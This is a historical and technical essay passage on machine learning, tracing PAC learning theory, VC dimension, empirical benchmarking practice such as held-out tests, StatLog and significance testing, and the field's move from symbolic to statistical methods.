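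All these systems need someone to supply the relations, which is a new form of the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. In 2025 some researchers began to use large language models for this. In one design, language models read ordinary text, propose a vocabulary of relations and translate the text into facts, providing background knowledge that no one has written down in logic. An ILP system then searches for the rules and checks each one against every example.

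Language models can also propose the rules themselves. In a study presented in 2025, João Pedro Gandarela, Danilo Carvalho and André Freitas had language models write theories in Prolog and revise them after an interpreter reported the errors. The largest models were competitive with Popper but had trouble following long chains of relations. Stronger models have appeared since then. Whichever program proposes the clauses, a Prolog interpreter can test whether they cover the positive examples and exclude the negative ones.

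## Valiant's standard: probably approximately correct

In the early 1980s, programs could learn clauses, trees and lists, but no theory specified how many examples they needed to learn reliably. Under Gold's identification in the limit, a learner was guaranteed to succeed only after some unknown number of examples. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Leslie Valiant, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, provided a way to calculate the number. His learners still learned logical formulas, but he defined success as producing, with high probability, a formula that is approximately correct. Researchers later called this *PAC learning*, for "probably approximately correct".

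### Logical formulas from random examples

Valiant thought that some kind of logic was almost unavoidable for representing general knowledge. He chose propositional logic because expert systems such as DENDRAL and MYCIN used essentially nothing stronger. He argued that it would be overambitious to learn in a language more powerful than those people had used successfully in hand-written systems.

In Valiant's model, the learner receives random positive examples of a concept, drawn from a probability distribution D that describes how often each case occurs in nature. D can be any distribution, and the learner does not know it. In some versions, the learner can also ask an "oracle", such as a human expert, whether a case belongs to the concept.

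Valiant showed that positive examples alone are enough for k-CNF, the formulas that join "or" clauses of at most k tests with "and". The method is:

1. Start with a hypothesis that contains every possible clause of at most k tests.
2. For each positive example, delete every clause that is false of it.

The Saturday-morning rule is the 2-CNF formula "(not sunny or humidity normal) and (not rain or no wind)". The algorithm keeps both clauses because they are true of all nine suitable mornings. It deletes "humidity normal or windy" because row 3 has high humidity and no wind. But it keeps "not cool or humidity normal", because every cool, suitable morning in the table happens to have normal humidity. Its hypothesis therefore rejects an overcast, cool morning with high humidity, which the rule accepts.

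If the rule is right, this learner never accepts an unsuitable morning, though it may reject suitable ones. The effect of a surplus clause depends on D. If cool, humid, suitable mornings are common, one will soon appear among the examples, and the learner will delete the clause. If they are rare, the clause will seldom cause a mistake.

### How many examples are enough

The version of the definition that Rivest used has both positive and negative examples and allows mistakes in both directions. It relies on three quantities:

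- The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it misclassifies a new case drawn from D.
- The accuracy parameter ε is the largest error that the user will accept.
- The confidence parameter δ is the largest acceptable chance that the learner will miss this target because its random examples were unrepresentative.

A class of concepts is *PAC learnable* if one algorithm meets these targets for every concept in the class, every distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially as the problem gets larger or the targets get stricter. The training examples and the new cases must come from the same distribution, so the guarantee for a rule learned from summer Saturdays does not extend to winter.

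For a finite hypothesis space H with |H| members, a short proof gives a number of examples, m, that is sufficient when the learner returns any hypothesis in H that fits all m examples.

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is greater than ε. The probability that a bad hypothesis agrees with one random example is less than 1 − ε.
2. The examples are independent, so the probability that it agrees with all m is less than (1 − ε)^m.
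3. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The probability that at least one of them fits all the examples is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m.
4. Since 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm).
5. The learner can return a bad hypothesis only if one fits, so it is enough that |H|e^(−εm) ≤ δ.
6. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

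For the Saturday mornings, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 10 × (4.977 + 2.996) = 79.7 for the 145 "and" clauses, so 80 examples are enough. For all 2³⁶ concepts, it gives 10 × (24.953 + 2.996) = 279.5, so 280 are enough. There can be more examples than the 36 possible mornings because random draws can repeat.

Restricting the hypotheses helps far more in larger problems. The table keeps ε and δ the same but uses 20 yes-or-no attributes, which allow about a million different cases.

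| Hypothesis space | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| single "and" clauses | 250 |
| 2-decision lists | about 54,000 |
| all concepts | about 7.3 million |

Mitchell had argued in 1980 that a learner with no bias cannot generalize beyond its data. The last row is consistent with this, since a learner that allows every concept needs about seven examples for each possible case. A learner restricted to "and" clauses needs only 250 examples, but they are useful only if some clause fits them, and none fits the Saturday mornings.

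The figure for decision lists uses Rivest's count. Each of the 801 possible clauses is absent from the list, paired with P or paired with N, and the clauses can come in any order, so there are at most 3⁸⁰¹ × 801! lists. The logarithm of this number is only about 5,400. For any fixed k, the logarithm grows polynomially with the number of attributes, and Rivest's greedy algorithm quickly finds a list that fits the examples. Together, these facts prove that k-decision lists are PAC learnable.

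### Short hypotheses

In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth applied the same reasoning to hypotheses with short descriptions. Fewer than 2¹⁰¹ hypotheses can be described in at most 100 bits, so with ε and δ as before, the formula gives about 730 random examples. If a hypothesis that short fits them all, the learner can be 95 per cent confident that its error is at most 10 per cent.

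The hypothesis may also grow longer as examples accumulate, provided it grows more slowly than they do. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter by Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani, calls a method that always finds such a hypothesis an *Occam algorithm* and proves that any fast one is a PAC learner. Storing the examples in a table does not qualify, because the table grows as fast as the data.

Finding the shortest hypothesis is often NP-hard, but a fairly short one is enough. Suppose the concept is an "and" clause with conditions on only a few of a great many attributes. Kearns and Vazirani's learner first finds the narrowest clause that covers all the positive examples. It then builds a shorter clause from that clause's conditions, at each step adding the one that excludes the most remaining negative examples. The number of examples it needs depends mainly on the number of conditions in the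 true clause and grows only slowly with the number of attributes.

The proof of this result uses only the number of hypotheses, so it does not justify Quinlan's preference for simple rules, although it appears to. The same guarantee would hold for any set of 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, however complicated, if the learner fixed the set before seeing the data. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* warns that key passages in the literature could easily lead readers to think their authors meant the theorem as a philosophical justification of Occam's razor.

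In 1990 Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse: a PAC-learnable class has an Occam algorithm if adding a list of exceptions to any concept in the class always gives another concept in the class. The length of their algorithm's hypothesis depended on δ, a limitation that Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

### The Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension

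Counting hypotheses does not work if there are infinitely many, as with the weights of a threshold unit. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already solved this problem by 1971. They counted the ways in which hypotheses can label a set of cases. A hypothesis space *shatters* a set of cases if it contains a hypothesis for every possible way of labeling them. The *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* is the size of the largest set that the space shatters.

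The "and" clauses for Saturday mornings have a VC dimension of 4. To see this, start with a sunny, cool morning with normal humidity and no wind, and make four variants:

- rain instead of sun
- high humidity instead of normal
- wind instead of no wind
- mild instead of cool

A clause can reject any selection of these variants and accept the others. For example, "sunny and no wind" rejects the first and third. Clauses cannot shatter any set of five mornings. To reject only one of the five, a clause must test an attribute that has one value for that morning and another value shared by the other four. Each of the five would need a different attribute, and there are only four. The space of all 2³⁶ concepts shatters the whole set of 36 mornings.

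Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, proposed this dimension as a measure of inductive bias, and published a fuller account in 1988. A lower dimension means a stronger bias. The "and" clauses have dimension 4, and the unrestricted language has dimension 36.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) proved that a class is learnable from a limited number of examples, whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. A threshold unit with n inputs has dimension n + 1, so it is learnable in this sense even though it has infinitely many possible weights. However, the general formula requires more examples than the counting argument does, with 2,248 instead of 80 for the "and" clauses.

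### Formulas that are hard to learn

A small hypothesis space is of little use if no fast method can find the hypothesis that fits. Finding a DNF of at most two clauses that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. In 1988 Pitt and Valiant published a proof that such formulas are hard to learn if the learner must answer with a formula of the same form. In the proof, D chooses each of any m labelled examples with probability 1/m, so a hypothesis with error below 1/m must fit all of them. A fast PAC learner that always answered with such a formula would therefore solve the NP-hard problem with high probability.

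The learner can avoid this difficulty by answering in the larger language of 2-CNF, but this requires more examples. With 20 attributes and the same ε and δ, about 470 examples are enough for two-clause DNF, compared with about 5,600 for 2-CNF.

For some classes, changing the language of the answers doesn't help. Valiant pointed out that a secure cipher is a function that is easy to compute but impossible to learn from examples, even if the learner chooses them. In 1989 Kearns and Valiant proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast algorithm can learn all logical formulas or all finite automata from random examples, whatever form its answers take.

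General DNF was the most important case for symbolic learning. Valiant thought people found DNF particularly easy to understand, and he expected that any practical system would have to allow for it. His methods could learn it only with an oracle. For DNF without negations, the learner takes a positive example that its formula does not yet cover, removes one condition at a time and queries the oracle on whether the remaining conditions still guarantee membership. The conditions it cannot remove form a new clause. Bruner's careful focusers worked in much the same way.

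Forty years later, it was still an open question whether a fast algorithm can learn general DNF from random examples alone. In 2001 Adam Klivans and Rocco Servedio found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly as 2 to the power of the cube root of the number of attributes, far better than exhaustive search but not polynomial. In 2016 Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz gave evidence that no polynomial algorithm exists, but their proof depends on an unproved assumption about random logic problems.

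### Was this the start of statistical machine learning?

Mitchell invited Valiant to speak at a machine-learning workshop soon after the paper appeared. Dietterich, who was there, told Mitchell that the talk puzzled him at first, but he came to value the freedom to give up the idea of a single right answer. A learner could be slightly wrong most of the time and produce "junk" some of the time, and still count as successful. Dietterich dates "the advent of statistical machine learning" from Valiant's paper.

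When Mitchell asked Valiant for the key idea, Valiant said that CNF formulas with three tests in each clause are PAC learnable, even though deciding whether any case at all satisfies such a formula is NP-complete. The learner can ignore cases that almost never occur, whereas someone deciding whether a formula can be satisfied has to consider all of them. This answer surprised Mitchell, who thought the paper had transformed the field by assuming that training and test examples come from the same random source, which made a theory possible.

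Vapnik and Chervonenkis had already studied learning from random examples without assuming a particular distribution before 1984. Blumer and colleagues based their methods on this work, which they called "pioneering work", but Valiant's paper does not cite Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Valiant mentions statistical pattern recognition only briefly, remarking that the field did not directly address how to represent general knowledge. His main additions were the limit on computing time and the analysis of particular classes of logical formulas.

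Dietterich's date is therefore better evidence of when statistical ideas reached researchers in symbolic learning than of when those ideas began. Valiant's theory also kept the older assumption that a correct formula exists, though the learner does not have to find it exactly. Vapnik's theory also covers cases in which two examples with identical descriptions can belong to different classes.

### Were the bounds too loose?

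The PAC bound has to hold for the worst distribution, concept and hypothesis that fits the data, so the number of examples it gives is usually higher than necessary. Suppose all 36 Saturday mornings are equally likely and the learner allows every concept. For 280 random draws, the bound guarantees only an error of at most 10 per cent, but the learner has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing all 36 mornings, after which it will make no errors.

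Buntine (1989), in *A Critique of the Valiant Model*, illustrated this objection with a steel plant that uses six yes-or-no attributes to decide which products to anneal, giving 64 possible products. With 200 examples and 90 per cent confidence, the bound allows an error of up to 23 per cent. The bound does not depend on which products are in the sample, so it stays at 23 per cent even if the sample includes all but four of them. The error is then likely to be nearer 4/64, or about 6 per cent.

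Buntine also objected to planning for the worst hypothesis. If a carton of 200 apples contains at most three bad ones, a person who picks one at random can be 98.5 per cent confident of getting a good apple. Most learning programs do better than a random choice of hypothesis, because they search for one that there is some reason to prefer.

He proposed a Bayesian alternative, which starts from prior beliefs about the distribution and the hypotheses and takes the actual sample into account. In 24 simulated samples, his estimate usually stayed just above the true maximum error but occasionally fell below it. He had generated the samples from the same prior his method assumed, so the test did not show how well the method works when the prior is wrong.

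Researchers who defended the PAC model conceded that it was poor at predicting how quickly a program's error falls in practice, but argued that an estimate based on one assumed distribution guarantees nothing if the real distribution is different, whereas the PAC bound holds for every distribution. The hardness proofs also remain useful, because a class that is too hard to learn from perfect examples does not become easier when some examples contain mistakes. Buntine himself accepted that the model gave valuable upper bounds.

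## How learning programs came to be tested and compared

PAC bounds were usually too loose to predict a particular program's error rate, so researchers had to measure it. Around 1980, few of them measured it on new cases.

### Checking for the intended formula

Dietterich remembers about thirty people giving about thirty completely different talks at the 1980 workshop. Most judged a program by whether it found the formula they had in mind. Dietterich told Mitchell that this kept almost everybody on toy problems, because researchers "had to know what the right answer was" before they could evaluate a method. The main exception was the Stanford group, which worked with mass spectra.

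Quinlan's Saturday mornings show why neither this check nor accuracy on the training examples was good enough. AQ can produce a four-clause description that classifies all 36 possible mornings exactly as the three-clause rule does, but someone looking for the three-clause rule would count it as a failure. A program that memorises the nine suitable mornings and rejects everything else gets all fourteen training examples right, but if the three-clause rule is correct, it gets 15 of the other 22 mornings wrong.

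A *held-out test set*, examples kept back during learning and used only to measure accuracy, would expose such a program. Some researchers already used one. Michalski and Chilausky tested their soybean rules on 340 separate cases, and Quinlan tested ID3 on chess descriptions it had not seen. Dietterich credits Pat Langley and others at the University of California, Irvine, with pressing the rest of the field to do the same.

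### An experimental science

In 1987 David Aha and fellow graduate students at Irvine set up an archive, later known as the UCI repository, of data sets that anyone could copy over the network. Researchers could now easily run different programs on the same examples.

In an editorial the next year, Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, argued that most learning algorithms were too complex for formal analysis, so the field needed experiments. He and his colleague Dennis Kibler soon expanded the editorial into a workshop paper. His advice included the following:

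- Choose the training and test sets at random, with no example in both.
- Compare the program with a trivial rule. If 90 per cent of cases belong to one class, 91 per cent accuracy is not impressive.
- Work out the best possible score where you can. If 30 per cent of the labels are wrong, 69 per cent accuracy is good.
- Remove one component of the program at a time and measure the difference, as neuroscientists study the effects of brain lesions.
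- Use artificial data as well as real data, so that you can vary the noise or the complexity of the concept separately.

Langley wanted experiments to explain why a method succeeds or fails. He saw little need for significance tests, since a researcher who uses artificial data controls both the program and its environment. In 2006, Drummond complained in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* that the field had done nearly the reverse. He said papers now needed large tables of results and a significance test but seldom explained the differences.

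### Trees against networks

At a conference in Detroit in 1989, three groups presented comparisons of symbolic programs with neural networks. Mooney, Shavlik and colleagues (1989) found in *An Experimental Comparison of Symbolic and Connectionist Learning Algorithms* that ID3, the perceptron and backpropagation, which trains networks with hidden units, were about equally accurate on new examples. Shavlik, Mooney and Towell (1991) published a fuller version, *Symbolic and Neural Learning Algorithms*, using five data sets, four of them from earlier work on symbolic learning. They trained each program on two thirds of the examples, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random divisions.

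| Data | Examples | Classes | ID3 | Perceptron | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soybean diseases | 289 | 17 | 89.0% | 92.9% | 94.1% |
| Chess endgame | 591 | 2 | 97.0% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Hearing disorders | 226 | 24 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 77.7% |
| Heart disease | 296 | 2 | 71.2% | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Pronunciation of "A" sounds | 444 | 18 | 63.1% | 57.2% | 66.4% |

Backpropagation was significantly more accurate than ID3 only on the soybean and heart data. It took about 150 times as long to train, typically over four hours compared with under two minutes.

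The perceptron did surprisingly well for a method that most researchers had abandoned twenty years earlier. The soybean and hearing classes were linearly separable in all ten training sets. Shavlik and colleagues thought this was most likely because people had designed the attributes very carefully. If so, the programs' scores partly reflect human work done before learning began. The data were also highly redundant, since randomly dropping half the attributes often lowered accuracy only slightly.

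The perceptron's poor result on heart disease is misleading. This version stopped as soon as its weights repeated. The repetition proved that no flat surface separates the classes perfectly, but the program did not then look for the best imperfect one. Linear discriminant analysis, the statistical method applied to the irises in the first section, also uses a flat surface. *Datasets used for classification*, a collection of published results, lists its accuracy on the same heart data as 84.5 per cent. The test procedure was slightly different, but this old method would probably have come first if the comparison had included it.

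Trees and networks can both express any function of yes-or-no attributes, so they differ mainly in inductive bias. A threshold unit can express the concept "at least five of these ten conditions are true" with ten equal weights, but a DNF formula needs 252 clauses. Recognising promoters, stretches of DNA that help to switch on a gene, partly fits this pattern. In an earlier experiment on 106 DNA sequences, Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier found that backpropagation was right 92 per cent of the time and ID3 82 per cent.

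Weiss and Kapouleas (1989) reached a different verdict at the Detroit conference, in *An Empirical Comparison of Pattern Recognition, Neural Nets, and Machine Learning Classification*. On four data sets with few attributes, they concluded that programs for learning rules or trees "clearly performed best". One set described 106 patients, 85 of whom had acute appendicitis. They trained each program on 105 patients, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every patient. By the percentages in *Datasets used for classification*, their own rule-learning program, PVM, classified 95 patients correctly, only four more than backpropagation and five more than the tree program CART. Diagnosing appendicitis in every patient would have been right for 85. Across the four data sets, CART beat backpropagation twice and lost to it twice.

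### Why networks pronounced English better

Most of these studies offered only guesses about why one method had beaten another. In *A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping* (1995), Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri tested possible explanations. Their task came from NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained to pronounce English. The program receives seven letters at a time and gives the sound and stress of the middle one, coded as 26 yes-or-no answers. ID3 needs a separate tree for each answer, whereas one network gives all 26.

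Small errors add up quickly in this task. If each of the 26 answers for a letter is right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, all 26 are right for only 77 per cent of letters, and a seven-letter word is entirely right only 16 per cent of the time.

Dietterich and colleagues drew 1,000 training words and 1,000 test words at random from a dictionary. They chose the size of the network by holding back 200 of the training words, and criticised the "common, but unsound practice" of adjusting a program until it does well on the test set. The network pronounced 70.6 per cent of letters and 13.6 per cent of words correctly, compared with 65.6 and 9.6 per cent for ID3. They considered three explanations:

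- *ID3 had fitted accidents in the training data.* They tried a chi-square test, pruning, and conversion to rules, but none of these improved its accuracy.
- *The network gained by sharing hidden units among its 26 outputs.* They trained 26 separate networks instead, which worked only with a training set of 50 words. Accuracy on letters fell from 49.2 to 46.3 per cent, but the networks' errors became less like ID3's. Sharing therefore helped the network without explaining how it differed from ID3.
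- *The network captured statistical information that ID3 missed.* Both programs often gave 26 answers that matched no legal combination of sound and stress, and the researchers replaced these with the nearest of 324 legal combinations. They now allowed only combinations that occurred in the training words, and settled ties in favour of the most frequent. ID3 rose to 70.1 per cent of letters and 13.0 per cent of words, while the network rose only to 71.5 and 14.3 per cent.

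Most of ID3's disadvantage thus came from ignoring how often each combination occurs, which a program can find by simple counting.

Results can also depend more on the version of a program than on the choice between methods. On a similar pronunciation test, Shavlik and colleagues' ID3 got 49 per cent of letters right with its chi-square test and 62 per cent without it. A better way of combining its answers raised this to 65 per cent, while backpropagation got 72 per cent.

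### Telling a difference from luck

A program can score higher than another because its test set happened to suit it. The pronunciation results show one way to check. Both programs were right on 4,239 letters of the test words and both were wrong on 1,618, and these letters do not help to show which program is better. They disagreed on the other 1,385, where the network was right 873 times and ID3 512 times. If the two were equally good, each would win about 692 of these, give or take √1385/2, or about 19. The network won 180 more than that, nearly ten times the usual variation. (Letters in the same word are not independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests.)

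This is the idea behind McNemar's test, one of five that Dietterich compared in 1998. He found that it rarely detected a difference where none existed. He warned researchers never to use two popular alternatives, which produced such false positives too often. One treats the two programs' scores as separate samples. The other applies a t-test to results from several random divisions of the same data, which are not independent because the training sets overlap. Dietterich and his colleagues had used both in their pronunciation study, and Shavlik and colleagues had used the second. The significance levels in both studies were therefore less reliable than they looked, though the pronunciation gap is large enough to be significant under McNemar's test too. Dietterich described this period to Mitchell as one of "basically becoming statisticians".

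### One attribute is often enough

In 1993 Robert Holte of the University of Ottawa raised a more awkward question about the data. His program, 1R, bases its whole rule on a single attribute:

1. For each value of an attribute, predict the most common class among the training examples with that value.
2. Count the errors that this rule makes on the training examples.
3. Do the same for every attribute, and keep the one with the fewest errors.

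For the Saturday mornings, a rule using outlook alone labels sunny mornings N and overcast or rainy ones P, which gets ten of the fourteen rows right. A rule using humidity alone also gets ten right.

Holte tested 1R on sixteen commonly used data sets. On nearly all of them, its rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than the trees of C4, a forerunner of C4.5. In voting records from the US Congress, for example, a member's vote on freezing doctors' fees identifies the member's party about 95 per cent of the time. A chess endgame was a clear exception, with one attribute giving the right result for about two thirds of the positions and a full tree for 99 per cent.

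Holte's result shows that high accuracy on most of these data sets was weak evidence for a sophisticated learning method. Complicated rules can still be useful, as the chess example shows. Holte doubted that the data sets were representative of those found in practice.

### No overall winner

The largest comparison of the period was StatLog, a European project described in a 1994 book by Michie and colleagues. Ross King, Cao Feng and Alistair Sutherland reported in 1995 that the best method depended critically on the data. Symbolic programs tended to do well when attributes had very uneven distributions or when many of them were categories instead of numbers.

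The project's leading methods scored similarly on data about diabetes in 768 women. *Datasets used for classification* reports accuracies of 77.7 per cent for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, 75.2 for backpropagation, 74.5 for CART and 73.0 for C4.5. Predicting that nobody had diabetes would score 65.1. With so few cases, the 95 per cent range for the top score is 74.6 to 80.5, so the order of the leading methods means little. StatLog's nearest-neighbour program, which classifies a case by the most similar training examples, scored only 67.6. Another group later reached 76.7 with the same kind of method by using 23 neighbours and weighting the attributes.

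Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. For one set of heart patients, the StatLog researchers counted a missed illness as five times as serious as a false alarm. By that measure, several tree programs that did not use this weighting did worse than a rule that classified every patient as ill.

When classifiers have similar error rates, practical differences may matter more. Lee and Lippmann compared eight classifiers on two speech tasks and two artificial ones. The error rates were statistically equivalent on almost all the tasks, but memory and training time differed by orders of magnitude.

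### What the benchmarks left out

These comparisons give good evidence about one kind of problem, a table in which every case has the same attributes. This format suits ID3, neural networks and most statistical methods, but it doesn't test the main advantage of other early programs. FOIL can learn the relation "can reach" for networks of any size, and an explanation-based program can start from a theory of its subject. To include such problems in a standard comparison, someone must first turn the relations or the theory into attributes, which is often the hardest part. A program that scores poorly on the resulting table may still be good at the task it was designed for.

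Even for attribute tables, a benchmark is rarely a random sample of the cases a program will meet. Drummond gives the example of a DNA data set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although real sequences have about twenty negatives for every positive. Suppose a program accepts 95 per cent of the positives and 5 per cent of the negatives. On the benchmark, 95 per cent of the cases it accepts are positives. In real sequences fewer than half would be, because it would accept about 100 negatives for every 95 positives. Drummond also objects that researchers often tuned their own program and ran its rival with default settings.

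### Michie's criterion

In 1988, the year of Langley's editorial, Donald Michie proposed a different standard. He distinguished three criteria for machine learning:

- *Weak*: the program uses examples to improve its performance on later cases.
- *Strong*: it also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- *Ultra-strong*: people can also use what it has learned to perform the task better themselves.

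All the comparisons above, including the StatLog project that Michie helped to lead, scored programs only by the weak criterion or by speed. A network with thousands of weights can meet the weak criterion as well as a short list of rules can. A large decision tree meets the strong criterion but may fail the ultra-strong one, as Shapiro found when experts could not understand ID3's large chess trees.

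Langley accepted that understandability could be informative, but considered it irrelevant unless performance also improved. This is a reasonable safeguard, since a clear rule may be wrong. But once accuracy became the usual condition for publication, researchers had little reason to study anything else. Drummond says interest in intelligibility declined partly because researchers had no way to measure it.

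The field lost both an aim and a useful way to check its results, which was to read what a program had learned. Marion Edwards read the soybean rules and found contradictions between them and the data, and Verhoef and Wesselius read Quinlan's chess tree and found errors in it. A test set taken from the same faulty table would not have revealed such mistakes.

Michie's ultra-strong criterion can be measured by testing people before and after they see what a program has learned. Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues did this in 2018 with rules from an ILP system. Their participants could not learn a relational concept from the examples alone, but they applied it correctly once they had the program's definition. In a later study of simple games, Muggleton's group found that learned rules could also make people play worse.

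## Why the field moved to statistical methods

Once researchers judged learning programs mainly by their accuracy on new cases, methods from statistics and engineering could compete directly with those from artificial intelligence. The machine-learning community was then only about ten years old and had partly defined itself by its distance from statistics and engineering.

### A field that began inside AI

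Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, Ryszard Michalski of the University of Illinois and Tom Mitchell, then at Rutgers University, organised the 1980 workshop. Dietterich told Mitchell that John Anderson spoke there about models of human thinking, and that Mitchell presented LEX, a program for learning to solve problems in integral calculus. The organisers also edited a book, *Machine Learning: An Artificial Intelligence Approach* (1983), whose subtitle shows their allegiance to artificial intelligence.

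Langley's editorial in the first issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, in 1986, placed the field much closer to AI and cognitive psychology than to *pattern recognition*, the engineering field that sorts images, sounds and other signals into classes. Early AI had paid a good deal of attention to learning, he wrote, but pattern recognition then separated from AI and took most learning research with it. AI researchers concentrated on representing and using knowledge, and by the mid-1980s they thought they understood this well enough to return to learning. The first issue had papers on decision trees, explanation-based learning, Soar, and a program that Zytkow and Simon compared with the reasoning of early chemists. Quinlan's paper on decision trees, which included a chi-square test for noisy data, came closest to statistics.

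Machine learning began to look like pattern recognition again in the late 1980s, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Mitchell calls the integration of statistical and probabilistic methods the theme of the 1990s.

Explanations of this change often conflate why researchers turned away from logic with why they adopted statistics. Some researchers who were disappointed with logic chose approaches other than statistics. In the 1990s Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots that had no internal model of the world, and others wrote programs that imitated evolution.

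### What weakened logic

Mistakes in the data led ID3, CN2 and C4.5 to adopt statistical techniques. Significance tests and pruning let these programs tolerate such noise while still producing trees or rules. Noise is the most obvious cause of the move to statistical methods, but it doesn't explain why many researchers went on to methods whose results nobody can read.

A harder problem for logical methods was that some tasks, such as forecasting, have no exact rule that could be written as a logical expression. For these tasks, a program can learn at most how likely each outcome is.

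The collapse of the expert-systems business also hurt symbolic research. In *Between the Booms*, his column in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how investors stopped funding AI companies in the late 1980s and grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986 and fell until about 1999. Symbolic learning suffered in particular because its main practical promise had been to relieve the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck in building expert systems.

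Companies continued to automate decisions with rules, however, under the name "business logic", and *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction* (Langley and Simon, 1995) reviewed recent expert systems built with learned rules. The collapse also cut support for AI in general, so it helps explain why symbolic work shrank but not why statistics took its place.

Dietterich considers the return to attribute tables one of the big shifts of the 1980s. Someone first had to devise attributes that captured the important relations, which he describes as "feature engineering those away". ID3, a neural network and a statistical classifier could then all learn from the same table. For him, the breakthrough was realising that the neural-network researchers, a separate community with a background in signal processing, were trying to solve exactly the same problem as he was.

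The table format is still standard. Statistical learners typically need their data in a single table with numerical columns, according to *Propositionalization and Embeddings* (2020). *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes most conventional machine learning as working from a fixed list of attributes for each example.

Putting data in tables removed the one advantage relational programs had over other methods. Other logical methods, such as AQ and ID3, could still derive descriptions from tables, but they now competed directly with statistical methods.

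### Statisticians a hundred metres away

Dietterich was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford while Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani, who became two of the best-known researchers in statistical learning, were doctoral students in the statistics department about a hundred metres away. He never met them, and he told Mitchell that even if they had met at a party, they would not have realised that their fields were about to collide. In his experience, no one at Stanford taught *Pattern Classification and Scene Analysis*, the 1973 textbook by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, which began with the problem of learning from labelled examples.

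At Bell Labs, Isabelle Guyon and her colleagues read Duda and Hart "almost like the Bible", as Dietterich puts it. Vladimir Vapnik joined the laboratory from the Soviet Union, and together they developed the *support vector machine*. This method separates two classes with the flat surface that has the widest margin, the distance that appears in Novikoff's theorem about the perceptron. When no flat surface can separate the classes, it adds new features to the original ones. For example, if true is written as +1 and false as −1, the product A·B is −1 exactly when one input is true and the other false. A threshold unit that also receives this product can therefore compute exclusive-or with a single weight of −1.

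Adding every product of two inputs as a new input soon requires a lot of computation. Rosenblatt's retina had 400 points, which form 79,800 pairs. A *kernel* is a formula that avoids this work. For two cases x and z, (1 + x·z)² equals the result of writing out both cases with all their products, suitably scaled, then multiplying the two lists term by term and summing. The learning method uses only these kernel values, so it never has to write out the lists.

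In the early 1990s Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman and Hastie began to attend NIPS, the main neural-network conference. Dietterich remembers following the statisticians around the posters and hearing them say they had tried something similar in 1962 but could never get it to work.

Statisticians also brought ideas that worked. Breiman argued that making a learning method more stable, for example by averaging many trees, makes it more accurate. Suppose three classifiers are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. All three are right 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 per cent, so a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Real classifiers trained on the same data make similar errors, so the gain is smaller, and much of the work of combining classifiers is making them differ.

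Computer scientists reached the same idea through theory. Robert Schapire introduced boosting in his doctoral thesis to prove that a learner only slightly better than chance can be used to build an accurate one. Quinlan was suspicious of such combinations, pointing out that a vote among trees is equivalent to one huge tree, many of whose leaves would have no training examples. By the usual reasoning, such a tree should do badly on new cases, yet in Breiman's experiments accuracy on new cases kept improving after the combined trees fitted the training data perfectly. Dietterich thinks Quinlan's question of why these combinations work may still have no answer.

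Machine-learning researchers probably adopted statistical methods around 1990 because they had recently begun using shared tables of data and held-out tests. These let them recognise a statistician's problem as their own and see whether the statistician's solution worked better. Most of the methods were already old, so their existence cannot explain the timing.

### Speech recognition without linguists

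Language researchers had faced a similar choice earlier. In the 1970s most AI researchers thought a program would need a lot of knowledge to understand a sentence. Anthony Oettinger's examples, "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana", show why. A reader has to know that there are fruit flies but no time flies to see that "flies" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second.

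Fred Jelinek's group at IBM tried to recognise speech without such knowledge. Their approach treats the words W as hidden and the sound A as evidence about them, and looks for the words with the highest value of:

P(A | W) × P(W)

The first factor is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and the second, P(W), is the probability that someone would say those words. The group used a *hidden Markov model*, in which each hidden item depends only on the one before it. A program can therefore estimate P(W) by counting which words follow which in a large body of text.

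"Want to go" and "want two go" sound the same, so only P(W), the probability of the word sequence, can distinguish them. Suppose that in the training text "to" follows "want" 30 per cent of the time and "two" follows it 0.5 per cent of the time, while "go" follows "to" 2 per cent of the time and follows "two" 0.01 per cent of the time. After "want", the probability of "to go" is 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006, and that of "two go" is 0.005 × 0.0001 = 0.0000005. The program chooses "to go", which is 12,000 times as probable, without using any rule of grammar.

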